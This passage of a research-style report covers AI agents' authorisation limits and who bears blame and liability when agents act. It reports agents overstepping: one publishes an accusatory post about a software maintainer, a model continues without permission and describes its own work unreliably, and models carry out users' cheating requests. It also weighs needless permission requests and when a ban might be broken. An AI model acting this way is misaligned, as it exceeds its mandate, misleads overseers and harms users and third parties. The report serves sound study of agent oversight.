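The request also came from the researchers' written scenario, so it is not evidence that participants would have handed over a message of their own. Some may have felt that they had given full permission but thought that good software should ask again before a final step, as many programs do before permanently deleting a file. They would then be objecting to the design, and it would be misleading to say that the agent exceeded its authority.

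An experiment could separate these explanations by letting students choose whether to see the email before it goes out. If students who chose not to see it still objected afterwards, an unclear instruction could not be the reason.

### Explicit, implied and absent authorisation

Authorisation is *explicit* if the user has stated it, *implied* if a reasonable user would take the action to be part of the request, and *absent* otherwise. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which tests coding agents, groups explicit and implied authorisation as the user's "effective mandate", or what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. It treats crossing a stated limit as worse than crossing an unstated expectation, and also considers whether the task strictly required the action.

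Some actions are clearly outside any mandate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent whose contribution to a software project was rejected because an AI had written it. The agent looked up information about the person responsible and published a post accusing him of discrimination. These three cases are harder:

| Case | Explicit | Implied | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to "email my professor about the deadline", the assistant mentions that a teammate has done no work | Sending an email about the deadline | Including the details the professor needs to answer | Reporting the teammate |
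| Asked for a two-day schedule, it also saves a copy as a new file | Working out the schedule and showing it | Reading her list of assignments | Saving the file, unless she usually wants a copy |
| Told to check a submission without changing any files, it repairs one that won't open | Opening and checking the files | Telling her about the problem at once | Repairing the file, which she has forbidden |

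In the first case, the instruction literally permits the email, but it describes a type of action, and any particular email contains details that the instruction doesn't mention. The student can't list them all in advance, and doing so would leave little for the assistant to do, so she delegates some discretion too. Reporting the teammate goes beyond that discretion because the professor can answer the question without that information and because the report affects someone else. The agent's access to her mail account determines only what it may do, which *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish from what the user asked for.

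The extra file comes from the OpenClaw study, where eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had written one. One complained that it "failed to mention" the file, which suggests that a line disclosing it would have removed much of the objection. Disclosure lets the student delete the file, though it doesn't authorise the file after the fact. Disclosure would have helped much less if the agent had overwritten her existing schedule. An agent can reasonably interpret implied authorisation more broadly when the user can easily undo the result.

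In the third case, the student may be grateful for a file that opens an hour before the deadline, but her gratitude may partly be outcome bias, and a repair can be necessary without being permitted. She may have had a reason for the ban that the assistant didn't know, such as a teammate still editing the file. If she can answer in time, the assistant should ask her. If she can't, the case for breaking the ban depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If a justified breach saves a task worth one unit and a mistaken one does 20 units of harm, the assistant would have to be right in more than 95% of its breaches for them to do more good than harm. A ban that it ignores whenever it expects a good result also protects the student only as well as its predictions do, and she probably set the ban because she didn't want to depend on those.

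Asking for permission too often is also a problem, though people seem to complain about it less. Of the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues identified on Reddit, 498 involved work outside the task, 276 involved a consequential action taken without asking, and 81 were needless requests for permission. These counts are a poor guide to how common each problem is, because they did not correlate with how often experienced users said they had encountered it.

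Agents seem to handle explicit limits better than implied ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark of harmless programming tasks that measures how often agents do things nobody asked for. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The agent had apparently followed that sentence rather than worked out the limits from the task. Stating limits is therefore worthwhile, but most users rarely do it, so the 17.1% rate is more relevant to them.

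### What people want agents to do

People disagree about which unrequested actions are acceptable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Of the 34 participants who had to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. About a third let it buy a $25 lounge pass or read private messages, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts all seven as overreach, but a call that nearly everyone approves is at least close to being implicitly authorised.

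Another 35 participants first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could tell the agent to go ahead, to ask, or never to do it, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond its tasks, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect, because people with rules saw only the requests they had chosen to see, and Yan did not assign all of them to their group at random. Still, people who choose to be asked do not necessarily reject actions beyond the agent's task.

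Wheeler and colleagues asked more broadly what people would delegate to an AI. Each of 289 American adults judged nine everyday scenarios, each from a different area of life, and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They wanted it to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none".

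The high score for communication may not conflict with the students' reaction to the email, because the scenarios included drafting messages, translating and summarising conversations, none of which requires the AI to send anything. The question was also about how much of the work the AI should do, not who should have the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this *bounded autonomy* and consider it a recurring preference. Only 8.8% of the open answers explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override, but the share of respondents who want that right is probably higher, because the open question was about how the AI should perform the task and didn't mention approval.

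Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to automate. Each extra point of trust in the agent went with about half a point more automation. However, the survey question was whether people trusted an agent "to complete this task", which is mostly about ability. Someone could answer "completely" and still worry about what else the agent might do during the task.

International evidence also suggests that people want agents to seek approval. The Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public views on AI, surveyed over a thousand people for *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if asking made the agents slower. Among people who used AI for work every day, 94% wanted a human to step in when it made a mistake. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide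 Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in the United States and India were more open to autonomous agents if these required final approval. According to Stanford CDDRL, a research centre involved in the forum, the 503 participants had first discussed the subject in small groups and questioned experts, so their views were probably better informed than most survey answers. Neither result shows how people would feel after receiving many approval requests in one day.

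### More capable, less restrained

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. It sometimes continued without asking for permission and described its own work less reliably. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The reports give no figures, so the size of the decline is unclear.

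The gain and the loss may be connected. Jain said the model had improved on "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Persistence helps an agent get past obstacles, but a missing permission can block a task just as a missing file can, and a persistent agent may try to get past both.

A good record is weak evidence that an agent will respect limits. Every task tests the agent's ability, but a task tests its restraint only if crossing a limit would help. Suppose crossing a limit would help in one task in 20, and the agent crosses it in half of those. Even a user who would notice every breach has about a 36% chance of seeing none in 40 tasks (0.975⁴⁰). If the agent instead failed at half of its ordinary tasks, she would have a 97% chance of seeing a failure within the first five. Developers can build tests in which crossing a limit would always help, but a user usually has to wait for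 such a task to come up in her own work.

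## Responsibility and blame when the AI acts

Suppose the student wants to fly home after her exams. Her assistant misreads the timetable and picks a flight that leaves during the last exam. The ticket costs €280 and is non-refundable. In one version, the assistant recommends the flight and she buys the ticket herself. In the other, she has asked the assistant to book a suitable flight, and it buys the ticket.

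Asking who is responsible for the €280 runs four questions together:

| Question | She buys on the assistant's advice | The agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the loss? | The assistant by misreading the timetable, and the student by buying | The agent by misreading and buying, and the student by asking it to |
| Who is to blame? | Partly the student, if a glance at her timetable would have shown the clash | Partly the student, if she had reason to expect such a mistake |
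| Who should pay? | The student pays the airline, and may have a claim against the developer | The same |
| Who feels responsible? | Probably the student | The student, perhaps less strongly |

Someone can be legally liable, or feel responsible, without being at fault. A company may owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody there was careless, and people often feel responsible for accidents they could not have prevented.

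In practice, people don't fully separate the first three questions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with 200 people each, one about AI and human advisers on bail decisions and one about AI and humans who made the decisions. Ratings of causation, blame and the duty to compensate tended to go together. Participants gave AI and humans similar ratings on all three for the same task, even though an AI program has no money to pay compensation.

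### The case for excusing the user

When the agent buys the ticket, the student can say that she never decided on this flight, did not know about the misreading, and had no chance to stop the purchase. None of this is convincing if she bought the ticket herself, because she chose the flight, could see when it left, and could have closed the page.

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person needs knowledge and control to be justly held responsible. An ordinary machine's manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

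Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The operator did not choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer could not predict it, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and calls this a *responsibility gap*.

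The model behind a language-model agent usually stays fixed between updates, so its developer can test it more thoroughly than Matthias's lift could be tested. But no test covers every request and website, and the developer still can't predict a particular purchase.

It is less clear that this excuses the developer. An airline cannot predict which suitcases it will lose, but it knows it will lose some, and people still expect it to pay for them. A developer who knows that an agent gets 2% of bookings wrong can also plan for the mistakes without knowing which bookings they will affect. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings.

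### What the user did decide

The student made decisions too. She chose the agent, described the trip, gave it her card details and let it pay without asking her. *Instrumental Robots* discusses a related argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm. He thinks that current AI acts under human supervision, and that we should therefore judge responsibility for its actions as we would when people act together.

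These decisions make the student responsible for taking a risk, which is different from choosing the wrong flight. If she had good reason to believe that the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, and each mistake costs €280, her expected loss was €5.60 per booking. If the time she saves is worth more than this to her, she was right to delegate, and blaming her because this booking went wrong would be outcome bias. She would deserve more blame if she had forgotten to mention the exams, or if the agent had made the same mistake last term.

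It may be fair for her to pay even if she did nothing wrong, just as someone who sensibly goes without travel insurance still pays when their plans change.

Delegation therefore changes when the student has to be careful. If the AI only advises her, she can check the flight just before she buys it, but if an agent buys it for her, she has to take most of her care earlier, when she chooses the agent, instructs it and limits what it may do. The argument for excusing her works only if she took that care, or if the agent's maker gave her no realistic way to take it.

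### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people judge a user who leaves more of the decision to an AI. About 160 people each read one version of a story in which an AI makes money by hacking bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

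| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the method | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

The user received much less blame when the AI chose the method, which supports the argument for excusing users. But the user had ordered a crime in the first version and had only asked for money in the second, and an innocent request deserves less blame than a criminal one, whoever chooses the method. The student means well in both versions of her story, so the drop in blame might be much smaller for her.

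People still gave the user a rating of about 50 even when the AI chose everything. In another of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. People considered the developer an important cause of the harm and the user less of a cause than before, but their ratings of the AI did not fall.

Advice also moves some responsibility away from the person who decides. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher scores put more on the adviser. When the decision-maker followed an AI's advice, the average was about 35, whether the behaviour was generous or selfish. The average for human advisers was slightly higher, at about 38. So even for advice, the fifth condition of advice research, that the person who decides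 answers for the result, is only roughly true.

An AI system that only gives warnings can also reduce how responsible people hold its user. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could only warn, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. After a crash, on a responsibility scale from −100 to 100, they rated the driver 28 points lower and the AI 47 points higher when the assistant was on than when it was off. They still held the driver more responsible than the AI, by 68 points. When the driver avoided the crash, they gave the two roughly equal credit. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel made no difference.

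In a second experiment, 194 people read the story with an ordinary warning device in place of the AI. Longin and colleagues report that this device did not reduce the driver's responsibility, but the driver's average responsibility rating was 17 points lower with the device on (95% confidence interval about 6 to 29). Any warning device may take a little responsibility off the driver. The clearer difference is that people held the AI itself partly responsible, but not the ordinary device, although they described both as tools.

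None of these experiments isolates the difference between advising and acting. Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's freedom, Longin and colleagues switched an adviser on and off, and Lima and colleagues compared AI with humans in each role. Researchers could test the difference directly by telling every participant about the same €280 mistake and varying only whether the student or the agent clicked "buy". They should also include a version in which the agent asks for approval and the student says yes, since that may be the worst position for her.

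### Having the last chance to step in

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about stories in which a car kills a pedestrian while a human and a machine share control. One drives, and the other monitors and can override. When only one of them made a mistake, people put most of the blame on whichever one it was. When the driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in, people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

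Sharing control with a person also reduced the machine's own rating:

| Who controlled the car | Machine's rating, first study (786 people) | Machine's rating, second study (382 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| A machine drove, a person monitored | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| A person drove, a machine monitored | 53.4 | 48.5 |

The figures average blame and causation, and the machine's figures combine ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so they don't show who people think should pay. The leniency toward machines also seems to depend on having a person nearby to blame. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes caused by a single driver, and they blamed machine drivers more than human ones. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the shared-control paper, found that people assigned some blame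 even to the occupant of a fully automated car, perhaps for getting in.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a similar pattern in real accidents and their news coverage. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who is blamed for a failure despite having had only limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, as the ethnography organisation EPIC summarises it, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

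One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's system detected the need to brake a few seconds before the crash but did not brake, and the back-up driver braked too late. A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal responsibility. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her a job that people are bad at, staying alert for hours while the car did nearly everything.

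The public doesn't seem to make much allowance for this difficulty. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people read about a car that drives itself for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver fails, and the car crashes. Participants rated distracted drivers as less aware of the situation and less able to prevent the crash than attentive drivers, but blamed them about ten points more.

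Participants put about equal blame on a driver who was reading the news and one whose mind had wandered after a long stretch with nothing to do. Blaming the first driver might be reasonable, because the distraction was itself a fault, but blaming the second is harder to justify. Participants also did not shift any blame to the manufacturer when the driver was less able to respond.

An agent that asks for approval gives its user a role like that of the person who monitors the car. If the student approves a command she doesn't understand and it deletes a shared project file, both she and the agent have made a mistake. The driving experiments suggest that her teammates would blame her more than the agent, and blame the agent less than if it had acted alone. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* provides similar evidence. Its participants considered the supervisor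 more responsible when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, but considered the other people and companies behind the AI less responsible.

It is fair to blame a user for approving a harmful action if the approval prompt let her judge it. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. If developers know that users miss most such commands, an unclear prompt shifts blame to the user more than it prevents damage.

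### Feeling responsible

The student's behaviour may depend less on how others assign blame than on how responsible she feels. Psychologists call the feeling of causing events through one's own actions the *sense of agency*. In 2012 Berberian and colleagues studied it with a flight simulator, in which people had to avoid other aircraft with varying amounts of help from automation. The more the automation did, the less control participants felt they had. The researchers also measured the sense of agency indirectly. People tend to perceive their own actions and the effects as closer together in time than they are, and this illusion weakened as automation increased.

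In the task, people pressed a button and saw the result almost immediately, so it is weak evidence of how a student feels when an agent buys a ticket an hour after she asked. The shopping experiment described earlier is closer to her situation, and in it previews and reasons largely restored people's feeling of control. A weaker sense of agency also doesn't have to mean less guilt, since the student may feel that the agent bought the ticket and still be angry with herself for letting it.

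If people feel less responsible for what an agent does, they may let it do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways:

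| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same whether participants had to delegate or chose to. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make it easier to profit from cheating because people don't have to ask for it explicitly. For example, they can turn a dial towards profit instead of writing "report a six when I roll a two".

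The 15% figure is less dramatic than it looks. The dial had seven settings, and only the most accurate one counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would have had a one-in-seven chance (14%) of counting as honest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest participants, so the dial's format cannot fully explain them.

When people ask a machine to cheat for them, the dishonesty may come from delegation in general rather than from instructing a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they were not clearly more likely to ask it of machines than of human agents. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the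 collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who chose another person to divide money for them tended to pick those who gave the least away.

Machines differed from people much more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests for full cheating across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% in the die-rolling task and 60% in the tax task. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating at the end of the user's message reduced the models' compliance the most. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often.

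The study compares delegating a task with doing it oneself, so it does not show that people are less honest when using an agent than when using an adviser. Its evidence about feelings is also only indirect, since Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. Still, the study is a reason to be careful about instructions such as "get me the refund, whatever it takes", because the agent may lie to the airline for the student without her ever deciding to lie.

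### Who has to pay

The best-known legal decision on wrong advice from a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline negligent, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

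The *Moffatt* ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned the seller's own chatbot. The student's assistant comes from a company that had nothing to do with the flight. If she relies on its advice, the ruling gives her no claim against the airline and only limited support for one against the developer.

The United States had rules for purchases by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, treats the actions of an "electronic agent" as those of the person who uses it. Two such agents can make a binding contract even if no human knows about or reviews it. The Act lets a person cancel a transaction after making a mistake with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct it. This helps a customer who accidentally types "11" instead of "1" into a shop's order form, but does not obviously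 help one whose own agent chose the wrong flight.

Under rules like these, the student probably owes the airline €280 whether she or the agent clicked "buy". Whether she can recover the money from the developer depends on their contract, consumer law, and whether the developer was careless.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against developers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a wasted air fare. The directive might help the student if a defective agent deleted her holiday photos, but she would need another legal basis to claim the €280.

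Legal liability thus differs from people's intuitions about blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI most when it chose the method, but an AI owns nothing, so it cannot compensate anyone. The user bears the loss unless she can recover it from a company.

### Reliance when someone else pays

Who bears the loss also affects how much people rely on an agent. Suppose the student believes that the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, and the time it saves is worth €4 to her. Her expected loss from delegating is €5.60, more than the time is worth, so she books her own flights. If the developer promises to refund half of any fare that the agent wastes, her expected loss falls to €2.80 and she starts to delegate. She now relies on the agent more, although her estimate of its accuracy hasn't changed.

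A refund offer could also improve her opinion of the agent, because a company that expected many mistakes probably wouldn't offer refunds. To separate the two effects, researchers could tell participants how often the agent errs and vary only who pays for its mistakes. Participants who can't lose anything, as in the mock shop, are in effect guaranteed a full refund, so such studies may overstate how much people would rely on the same agent with their own money.

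The expectation of blame can discourage people from delegating to an agent. An employee who books travel for her boss loses no money if the agent picks the wrong flight, but she may lose her boss's confidence. If she expects to be blamed for any mistake she fails to catch, she may keep booking by hand even though she knows the agent makes fewer mistakes than she does.
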